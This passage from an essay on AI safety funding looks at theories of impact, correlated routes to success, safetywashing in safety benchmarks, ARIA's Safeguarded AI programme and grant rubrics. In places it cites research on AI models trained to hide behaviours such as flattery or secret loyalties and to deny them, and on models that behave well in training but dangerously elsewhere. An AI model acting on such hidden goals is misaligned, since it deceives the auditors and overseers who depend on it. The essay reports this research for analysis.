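People often answer a small number with a long list. If the tool could reduce risk in ten ways, perhaps it doesn't matter that each is unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 0.6 percent chance each would together have a chance of

1 − 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 5.8%

But like the uses on Nanda's list, such routes are rarely independent. Suppose the first three links are separate for each route, while all ten routes rely on the same developer to hold back the model and the same rivals not to release an equivalent. Each route then has a 6 percent chance of getting through its own three links, and the two shared links have a 10 percent chance between them:

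0.1 × (1 − 0.94¹⁰) ≈ 4.6%

Adding more routes can't push the total above 10 percent. If all ten routes use the same tool, they also share the first link, because none of them works if the tool doesn't. The total then falls to 3.6 percent and can't exceed 5 percent however many routes are added.

| Number of routes | All independent | Last two links shared | First link and last two shared |
|---|---|---|---|
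| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 45% | Just under 10% | Just under 5% |

Treating the routes as independent exaggerates the total chance of success only moderately when there are ten of them, but greatly when there are 100. The shared links also affect what a funder should support next. If the routes share the last two links, going from ten routes to 20 would raise the total from 4.6 to 7.1 percent. Keeping the ten routes and doubling the chance that rivals hold off, from 0.2 to 0.4, would raise it to 9.2 percent without any new tools.

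Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to safeguards. If ten safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, that chance is 10 percent. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three that burden developers least, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but dangerously elsewhere. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the ratings are their own judgements. Still, anyone who presents a long list of routes could usefully make a similar table of the routes and the things that could block them.

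### How a claim moves between levels

People with evidence for the first link of a path can easily talk as if they had evidence for all five, even if they are honest. This can happen in several ways, and a single sentence of a grant application is enough.

An applicant can make a project sound important by describing how much the end state matters. For example, the engineers might write, "Human extinction would be the worst event in history. Our tool finds hidden goals in AI models, so it is one of the most important projects in the world." The first sentence would equally support a competing tool or a badly designed version of the same one. A funder can use the stakes to judge how much a given reduction in risk is worth, but not whether this project would reduce the risk.

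Another way is to report outputs as outcomes, as talent programmes do when they publish placement rates without a comparison group. The engineers' tool could have the same problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to confess them when asked. They gave an AI investigator various tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did not help the investigator, because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. The engineers could therefore be right that their tool finds evidence of hidden goals, even if it never helps anyone identify one.

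A summary can also make a possible use of research sound like an expected one. *How theory can help AI safety* argues for agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. It suggests that if researchers found a suitable mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction, engineers would have strong reason to build systems that match it. A funder might shorten this to "agent foundations will give engineers a safe design". That leaves out the condition that researchers find such a description, and it assumes that engineers with a strong reason to use it will do so.

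Some claims fit any end state. If the engineers wrote that their tool "supports a safe transition to advanced AI", people who want a moratorium, a single enforcer or defensive acceleration could all agree, because the phrase rules nothing out. Better cybersecurity also suits nearly every vision, but Delaney and colleagues checked nine of them before concluding this. One simple test is to ask the engineers to describe a world in which their tool would be useless. They might answer that under a strict worldwide ban on large models, it would have hardly anything to inspect.

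Finally, a path can include a step that no actor has agreed to take. The engineers may write "The developer then holds back the model" without a promise from any developer to do so. Amodei is more careful, and presents the 60- to 90-day wait he wants Congress to require as an early outline of a law. A campaign group would be wrong to treat that wait as already secured. Even an agreed step may achieve little. Lifland, for example, expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous AI by only two to three days.

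### Safety scores that track capability

One shift of this kind can be measured. When a model scores higher on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property, its developer may say that safety research has progressed. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether such scores reflected anything more than how capable the models were.

They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into a single capability score, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated,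 and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Answering questions hard enough for research on supervising superhuman AI | GPQA | 78% |
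| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely correlated with general capability. A company could have raised its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

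Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Two common measures of it had very different correlations with accuracy on the same test, 95.5 and 20.1 percent. A model's score on the first measure improves when it is right more often, as well as when it is better calibrated.

Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens because people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. The correlations don't show how common any of these reasons is.

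A property can be important even when the correlation is high. Truthful models, for example, may well be safer. But if bigger models would have become more truthful anyway, a project that improves truthfulness has a smaller counterfactual effect than its scores suggest. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark matters for existential risk either, as Ren and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that it doesn't necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality. Measurement can show that the first link is weaker than it looked, but it can't establish the other four.

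They still conclude that alignment theory, which reasons back from large risks to research problems, is a counterproductive guide and that measurement should replace it. This goes too far, because people need some idea of what could go wrong to decide which properties to measure.

The models in the study are now old, and later tests have separated safety from capability more successfully. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether models lie under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest (a correlation of about −60 percent). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relation between how capable models were and how safely they behaved.

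*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and again found that results depend on the scoring formula. One benchmark asks models to judge whether agents' recorded actions were unsafe. Models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test when safe and unsafe recordings counted equally, but 0.16 when only the safe ones counted. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

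The benchmarks also ranked models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 models on avoiding harmful tasks but last on recognising harmless recordings, because it labelled nearly all of them unsafe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, describes contradictory conclusions as the expected result of the field's current methods.

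Even a good safety benchmark doesn't directly measure harm in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how bad a failure is. They warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does. That harm also depends on how often people make each kind of request. So a funder who wants to know whether risk has fallen should ask what the score measures, whether it would have improved anyway, and who will act on it.

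### Stopping at a hand-over

Engineers who understand neural networks could reasonably object that they shouldn't also have to negotiate with rival AI companies. We don't expect smoke alarm manufacturers to run the fire brigade. Similarly, a project should be free to do part of the work needed to reach the end state and leave the rest to others.

This is a good reply if the project specifies the hand-over and somebody takes over the work. "The evaluation team at one company has agreed to run the tool on its next model before deciding on release" specifies who will use the tool and when, while "Developers will use the tool" is too vague. If such an agreement raised the chance of adoption from 40 to 90 percent, the chance of the whole path succeeding would rise from 0.6 to 1.35 percent, even if the tool stayed the same.

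The recipient must also be able to use what it receives. The investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment had the tools but often got no benefit from them. So the engineers might need to spend a month with the company's evaluators and watch them find a planted goal without help before calling the hand-over complete.

The evaluators can make the same argument, since their job is to report their findings to the executives, who decide what to do. The executives can fairly say that they don't control their rivals. Each person has a sensible reason to stop at their own step, but if nobody works on the last step, that limits what every project that depends on it can achieve. The 2024 plan had a similar gap, since its last step got the least effort.

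Somebody therefore needs to track the whole path, but it doesn't have to be the project. A funder with 20 grantees is better placed to do so than any one of them. For example, the engineers can do little about Shah's objection that a less careful developer will release a similar model anyway. It makes more sense to raise it with their funder, who could also pay for work on agreements between developers.

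### Basic research

The division of labour doesn't help a mathematician whose results may not have a user for decades. *How theory can help AI safety* concedes that it is very hard to see how papers on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would change what programmers at OpenAI type. It argues that people look for too direct a connection, and describes other ways in which theory has changed practice:

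- It can show that something is possible. Einstein's equation relating mass and energy implied that matter contains enormous energy, which gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity further.
- It can show that something is impractical. Chaos theory explains why nobody should try to forecast the weather a month ahead.
- It can describe behaviour roughly. Software engineers avoid certain algorithms because they know the running time will grow too fast, without calculating it exactly.

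According to the essay, agent foundations will probably produce mostly results of the third kind. For instance, a theorem might show that some outcomes become vanishingly unlikely under certain assumptions.

These are good reasons to fund theory, but the examples are all successes. To estimate the chance that a new theory will matter, we would also need to know about the theories that led nowhere. Theory can also take too long to become useful. Forty years passed between Einstein's equation and the first atomic bomb, and some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers next year. The delay matters less if AI systems can quickly turn theory into working methods, but then the project's path should include that step.

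*How theory can help AI safety* supports basic research, but says it is crucial for researchers to have at least some stories that run all the way to application, though these stories mostly don't guide their daily work. This seems a reasonable compromise, because theorists can choose problems by curiosity or mathematical taste and still tell a funder what kind of result the work might produce and whose decisions it could change.

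A funder may also support 50 theorists, believing that two or three will find something important. The funder is then claiming that the grants reduce risk as a group, so none of the theorists has to pretend that their own theorem will prevent a catastrophe. The same argument can support building capacity before anyone knows what to ask for.

### Invented probabilities

The most common objection to the five-link calculation is that its numbers are made up. Yudkowsky's objection is more specific. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people list many stages an event must pass through, give each a probability, multiply them, and conclude that the event is very unlikely.

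Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he calculated by giving Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each of six stages. Trump had passed four of them when Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

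Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't properly imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, so they underestimate the chance that the later ones will. They overlook other ways to reach the outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

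All three could affect the engineers' calculation. If a developer held back a model and published proof of a hidden goal, rivals might be alarmed enough to check their own models, and 0.2 could be far too low. The developer might also repair the model instead of shelving it, a possibility the table leaves out. The five figures are certainly middling. The product would be 2.2 percent if each were 0.1 higher and about 0.1 percent if each were 0.1 lower. Nobody can estimate them to within 0.1, so even that range is, if anything, too narrow.

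Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work a ridiculous example. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, and that he had left out alternative routes on purpose because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. One comment on the exchange quotes a participant in a forecasting project who said the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

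The method is sound if people avoid the three mistakes, but that is hard to do. The engineers should therefore take the list of links more seriously than the product of their estimates. They can learn from the list that the tool's accuracy is not their biggest problem, which would still be true if the estimates were somewhat wrong.

Some comparisons don't need the doubtful numbers. If two teams are building rival inspection tools that would go to the same developer and find the same problems, the last two links are the same for both. A funder can choose between the teams by asking which tool is more likely to work and be adopted, without guessing what other companies will do. Those links matter when the funder is comparing a tool with a different kind of project, such as an agreement between AI companies not to release models that fail inspection.

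### Whether the dispute is only verbal

The two sides may mean different things by "relevant". Ngo could be right that interpretability is worth doing, and Segerie could also be right that nobody has shown that it reduces risk. Many arguments about theories of impact would end sooner if people said which of these claims they were making.

But some disagreement would remain. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of producing a working tool that reaches a user, and nobody has described what happens after that. One funder thinks unplanned uses rarely come to anything, and gives the rest of the path a 10 percent chance. Another has seen many good tools used in ways nobody foresaw, and gives it 50 percent. The first funder estimates a 2 percent chance that the project reduces risk and the second estimates 10 percent, so they could easily disagree about whether to fund it.

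They disagree about how often useful work reaches people who can act on it. Evidence might help settle that, though definitions won't. For example, they could count how many of the safety tools published five years ago have ever been used by a developer in deciding whether to release a model.

### The least a project would have to state

For most projects, it seems fairest to require a path only as far as the hand-over. Staff can find out the facts needed to describe that path, and describing it exposes steps that nobody has agreed to take. A project should have to show the whole path only if it claims to bring the end state closer. Basic research that makes no such claim doesn't need a path. The table gives the minimum a project must show under each position, with an invented statement from the five engineers.

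| Position | The least a project must state | What the engineers might write |
|---|---|---|
| The project must show the whole path | The end state, each link on the way to it, who has to act at each link, and which link is most doubtful | "We want a world in which no company can release a model with a hidden goal. Our tool can reveal such goals, but developers must then hold models back and governments must make rivals do the same. We doubt the last step most, because no government has agreed to it." |
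| The project may stop at a hand-over | What it will deliver, who has agreed to take it, how they will use it, and who is responsible for the next step | "One company's evaluation team has agreed to run our tool on its next model. The chief executive will decide what to do if it finds something. We have no influence over other companies." |
| The project needs no path | What it hopes to learn or become able to do, whose decisions that might change, and what would make it stop | "We want to understand how models represent goals, which might one day help developers decide what to release. If we can't predict a model's behaviour better than simple tests after a year, we will stop. We don't claim to have reduced the risk of a catastrophe." |

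## Whether asking for written theories improves funding decisions

Most AI safety funders ask applicants for some account of how their work will help. A funder who reads one will understand the project better, but may still not know whether to fund it. To show that asking for these accounts improves decisions, we would need evidence that funders who ask choose projects that turn out better, not just that they receive clearer applications.

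### What funders ask for

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) puts theory of change first among its criteria. According to *Our grantmaking process*, its grantmakers are most excited about people with a concrete vision of how their work could make the transition to powerful AI safer or otherwise reduce the risk. An evaluator would usually ask for less, since a theory of change can stop at the programme's own goal. For ARM Fund, the engineers would also have to explain how three companies using their tool could reduce the risk.

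The fund will still back a project with a vague or indirect case if it considers the project good enough. It also funds risky projects that could have large benefits, and projects it could learn from. For example, its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical, partly to learn whether such videos could work.

One grantmaker studies each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other grantmakers can add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The published process has no separate score for the theory of change, so a good track record can make up for a weak theory. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

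Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied much of the theory itself when it invited technical safety proposals in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with eight marked as favourites and three as areas where applicants would face a high bar. It also explains the worries behind the list, which are that AI agents of roughly human ability might develop goals that conflict with their developers', and that today's safety techniques might stop working once AI becomes much more capable than people. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy might later ask them to connect their proposal to these worries.

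The engineers would have found this call easy to answer because the funder had already decided that practical uses of interpretability were worth paying for. They would mainly have had to explain their own project. But an error in a funder's theory affects every grant in the round. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew. It also set a high bar for new ways to align superintelligence, while acknowledging that the existing approaches might all be inadequate.

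Open Philanthropy published six criteria for AI governance grants. The first is whether the applicant's theory of change justifies the proposed activities. The others are track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and whether the grant is a suitable size.

*Grant applications and grand narratives*, a July 2023 post by an applicant to three other funders, quotes the questions on their forms. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Lightspeed asked what impact the project would have on the world, and by what path. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked for the organisation's plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

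| Funder | What the applicant has to explain | Level of the question |
|---|---|---|
| ARM Fund | How the work could reduce AI risk | A project or person, with a path that runs as far as lower risk |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research, 2025 | A project in a listed area and, if asked, its link to the funder's worries | A set of tasks, since the funder supplies the theory of impact for the agenda |
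| Open Philanthropy, AI governance | Why the activities follow from the theory of change | A programme |
| LTFF and Lightspeed, 2023 | The goal, how the applicant will know it has been met, and the path to impact on the world | A programme, with a last step far above most programmes' reach |
| SFF, 2023 | How the organisation will improve humanity's prospects | An organisation, in terms close to a theory of victory |

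An applicant could reasonably give the third funder in the table the engineers' hand-over statement as a complete answer, but the last funder would see it as half an answer.

### A funder that writes its own theory

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, asks its programme directors to publish a thesis and then pays teams to carry out parts of it. David Dalrymple published the first thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme in February 2024 and revised it after public comments. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether another AI was mathematically certain, or at least very likely, to stay within agreed safety limits.

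The programme had three strands, and Dalrymple paired each with an objection it was supposed to refute:

- **Tools:** nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.
- **Machine learning:** even if somebody could, training an AI that provably met the specification would not be economically competitive.
- **Applications:** even if it were competitive, businesses would use ordinary AI instead.

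This is a good way to write a theory, because if a strand fails, readers know which objection still stands.

Dalrymple also included an "aspirational theory of change", which was really a theory of victory. He hoped to convince scientists that AI with mathematical guarantees could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, and could earn more than 5 percent of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime. Rival powers would then have a reason to agree to develop only this kind of AI. In a simplified model of their choices, he put the current perceived figures at 30 years and 3 percent, which a successful programme would change to 13 years and 6 percent.

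The comments on the first version led ARIA to move early work on applications from last place to second, so that future users could influence the tools. A larger change came in November 2025, when ARIA announced that it had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the strand was meant to produce, so funding them would make little difference.

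The published theory did not lead automatically to the decision to cancel the selection. Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably reject every team, but he did not think of cancelling so close to the deadline until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

By May 2026 Nora Ammann was running the programme and had published a new thesis. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million intended for machine learning has gone to the tools instead. In the new thesis, the programme also drops its hope of timely international agreement on gatekeepers, which now looks less likely, and aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a mathematically verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

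In May 2026, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had fully funded its tools strand, had some money left for applications, and was due to end in late 2027. Its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, invites proposals for applications in quarterly batches but says that a batch may produce no awards.

ARIA changed its theory of victory but kept most of its work on tools, since good verification tools could be useful in both end states. The original theory may therefore have had little influence on the programme, because the tools might have looked worth building under almost any theory of victory.

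Still, ARIA shows an advantage of having the funder write the theory. If a research team had won the £18 million based on the 2024 thesis, it would have had little reason to tell ARIA that the team's work was no longer needed. ARIA could move the money without anyone losing a grant. Because both versions are public, outsiders can also see what changed.

The revision made the programme harder to judge in one respect. In 2024 Dalrymple promised a demonstration in at least one field where AI would beat existing operations on performance and robustness, and where full use would bring gains of billions of pounds. Ammann defines success during the programme as "credible proof points", and people can disagree about whether a proof point is credible. Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends, though each should still potentially be worth hundreds of millions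 of pounds a year. A funder that revises its theory in public should also say whether it met the old targets.

### Judging grants without a rubric

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders need to write down much more about their own decisions. He had run the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that shut down after the main funders turned it down for funding. That gives him a personal stake, but he published the funders' replies, so readers can judge some of his evidence.

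Green-Lowe complained that the five largest institutional funders judged AI governance grants informally. In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas but doubted the group's "political aptitudes" and found the group's lobbying record too weak. Open Philanthropy gave no scores and did not explain what record would have been strong enough. By his reading, the letter touched on at most three of Open Philanthropy's own six criteria. Longview Philanthropy wrote only that it had found more promising opportunities, and the LTFF sent a standard rejection.

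He compared this with his five years helping about 30 American counties award grants for homelessness services. Applicants knew in advance that a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualitative criteria, and everyone could see the results.

Green-Lowe would let AI safety grantmakers overrule such scores if they wrote down why. He argued that people who have to score each criterion are less likely to favour a project because they know the applicant or find the subject familiar. He suspected funders of such favouritism because, by his count, their teams had almost four people with a research background for every expert in political advocacy.

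He also thought applicants would make better decisions if they knew the standard. If funders had told him in 2023 what they expected for their money, he might have changed his group's work or never started it, which would have saved about $2 million. He estimated that half a percent of a $100 million grant budget could pay for two full-time staff to develop rubrics.

Grantmakers gave several replies, some to Green-Lowe and some in other discussions:

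- Applicants would chase the points. If funders rewarded meetings with Congress, advocates could arrange hundreds of useless ones.
- The LTFF deliberately has managers with different principles. One of them doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria.
- Accurate estimates of cost-effectiveness are too hard. Another LTFF manager had once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe, but later concluded that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement.
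- Funds lack staff. Few suitable people want to make grants full time, and assessing new recruits takes time away from assessing grants.

Green-Lowe answered the first reply by proposing extra points for the quality of meetings, and observed that restaurants rarely pass a hygiene inspection without cleaning the kitchen. The second reply is wrong as a claim about philanthropy, since he linked to several foundations' rubrics.

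But a hygiene inspector knows that dirty kitchens make people ill, whereas Green-Lowe himself wrote that it is unclear how a governance paper reduces the risk of catastrophe, or how anyone would recognise a successful one. If so, a funder has no good basis for giving papers eight points and meetings three. Scoring would make its decisions more consistent without necessarily making them better. The measures he suggested for advocacy, such as meetings, media mentions and edits to bills, are also mostly outputs or early outcomes.

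His case for written reasons holds despite this objection. A funder doesn't need to know the right weights to record that it rejected an advocacy group because it expected no bill to pass within two years. It can later check whether one passed. One fund manager opposed rubrics partly because he preferred to make concrete predictions about projects and learn from the results. Longview says it gives donors quantitative predictions for the grants it recommends. If it did the same for a sample of rejected grants, it could find out whether it had turned down good projects.

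Rubrics can also change behaviour when nobody intends them to be binding. The organisers of one funding round gave evaluators AI-generated suggestions based on seven features that had made earlier notes useful. They meant the suggestions as a nudge, but accepted that an evaluator could have taken the list as a requirement. Someone planning to rebuild the tools disliked the rubric and wanted to give evaluators more freedom.

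### What happens to a theory after someone writes it

Being able to check a theory later is of little use if nobody looks at it again. Two reviews from programme evaluation directly address whether people go back to their theories, but research on funding decisions doesn't.

Chris Coryn and colleagues (2011) examined 45 evaluations published between 1990 and 2009 that described themselves as theory-driven. They checked whether evaluators had followed five principles, including using the programme's theory to choose their questions, plan the study and decide what to measure. In many cases the theory seemed to have little influence on the evaluation, which could have been done in much the same way without it.

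Erica Breuer and colleagues (2016) reviewed 62 papers on theories of change in public health and recorded how each paper described the theory being used.

| What the paper described | Papers, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| How people developed the theory | 49 (79%) |
| Using it to develop the health programme | 18 (29%) |
| Using it to evaluate the programme | 49 (79%) |

The last figure may be too favourable because the review covered papers that reported using a theory of change. A clinic that wrote one for a funder and then forgot about it would probably not have published a paper. Many of the papers also gave too little detail to show how much difference the theory had made.

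It matters more for funders that only 29 percent of the papers described using a theory before the programme started, when a theory can most easily improve it. An applicant who has already settled on a project and writes the theory to complete a form is even less likely to change the project.

Neither review compared programmes with and without a written theory, so they can't show that writing one improved results. But they suggest that a funder should plan how it will use the theory after awarding the grant. In the engineers' case, the funder could pick one doubtful link, such as adoption by a company, and ask about it after six months.

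### Good stories and modest projects

The applicant in *Grant applications and grand narratives* wanted to test vegans in the effective altruism community for nutritional deficiencies and treat any problems. The project was narrow and useful, but it felt "small and sad" next to a question about its impact on the world. The applicant felt an urge to claim more impact and certainty than the evidence supported. While applying for money to review research on stimulants, the applicant also began adding plans to help people experiment on themselves, but removed them after realising that the form had encouraged a project nobody wanted to run.

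Dishonest people don't have this difficulty, and underconfident people may never apply. Insiders also have an advantage. The applicant once won a grant after explaining little more than that the project would improve how effective altruists reason, but dared to write so little only because they knew the judges, who had promised to ask follow-up questions.

One commenter replied that applicants exaggerate in any competition for money, whatever they are asked, and that experienced grantmakers can spot it. Another added that a project that doesn't fit a story about large effects may be less likely to have them. That is often true, but the nutrition project worked mostly by a route the applicant hadn't predicted. A blog post about iron led several senior people to get tested on their own. A grantmaker who judged only the applicant's written theory would have missed that route.

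One of these commenters, an applicant, had used ChatGPT to describe a well-understood project in suitably grand prose, and worried that others would use it to appear to understand projects they didn't. With the models of 2026, almost anyone can produce a fluent theory of change in a minute, so funders can learn less about an applicant from good writing than they could in 2023. They can probably learn more from a short conversation about the theory's weakest link.

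Written theories can also favour projects with fewer steps, because reviewers find them easier to believe. If each step has an 80 percent chance of working, a project with three steps succeeds 51 percent of the time and one with six steps 26 percent. If the six-step project would do five times as much good when it succeeded, its expected value would be about two and a half times as high. A panel that scored only how convincing each theory was would still choose the three-step project. The ARM Fund's willingness to make risky bets is a sensible correction for this, though it also gives grantmakers more room to fund whatever they like.

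Asking applicants a different question might help. *Grant applications and grand narratives* proposes that funders list common intermediate goals, so that an applicant has to explain only how the project would achieve one of them. Applicants could also describe their project's possible results at the 5th, 50th and 99th percentiles. The engineers could then say that their tool will probably go unused, and also explain what would happen if every developer adopted it.

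*What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that when funders only evaluate incoming proposals, every applicant has to be good at both choosing a project and carrying it out. Some excellent engineers are poor strategists, so a funder could instead write the theory itself, as ARIA does, and then look for people who can do the work. This would do little to solve Muehlhauser's problem, though, because a funder who doesn't know which goals are good can't write a reliable theory for anyone else.

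Theories become outdated no matter who writes them. AI progress undermined the reason for ARIA's machine-learning strand less than two years after it began, and many research grants last that long. A funder that asks for a theory only at the start may later hold a grantee to assumptions that both have abandoned.

### An experiment on real proposals

Funders could test whether written theories help them choose projects. Applicants would put their theory of change on a separate page, and two panels with no shared members would score every proposal, one with the page and one without. Before anyone received money, the funders would agree on how to judge the projects' results. They might check whether each project met its milestones after one year and whether its intended users had adopted the work after two. Outside researchers who had not seen the scores could rank the projects' outputs by quality.

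If the theories help, the scores from the panel that read them should predict those results better. Suppose scores correlate with later results at 0.35 when reviewers see the theory and 0.20 when they don't, and the two panels' scores correlate with each other at 0.6. The study would then need results from about 250 projects to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so several funders would probably have to take part.

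To test whether written theories improve their decisions, funders couldn't fund only the highest-scoring proposals, because they would never learn how the others would have done. They could choose by lottery among mid-ranked proposals and follow rejected projects that find money elsewhere.

A third panel could read versions of the theories that an AI model had rewritten, all in the same plain style. If this panel's scores predicted results better than the scores of the panel that read the originals, the applicants' prose had been misleading reviewers.

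Writing a theory might also lead applicants to design better projects, which this experiment would not detect. To test that, funders could ask a random half of applicants to write a theory before submitting a plan, then compare the funded projects from each half. They would need about 175 funded projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a modest improvement of 0.3 standard deviations. They would also have to choose projects by the same method in both groups, ideally without looking at the theories.

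Two years is a long time to wait if the shorter AI forecasts are right. A quicker study could use old applications, with the answers about impact removed for half of the new reviewers. The results of the old projects are already known, so the scoring might take only weeks. But some reviewers would recognise the projects, and funders have results mainly for projects they funded. Even the full experiment would measure only milestones and adoption, since nobody could tell after two years which of the 250 projects had made a catastrophe less likely.
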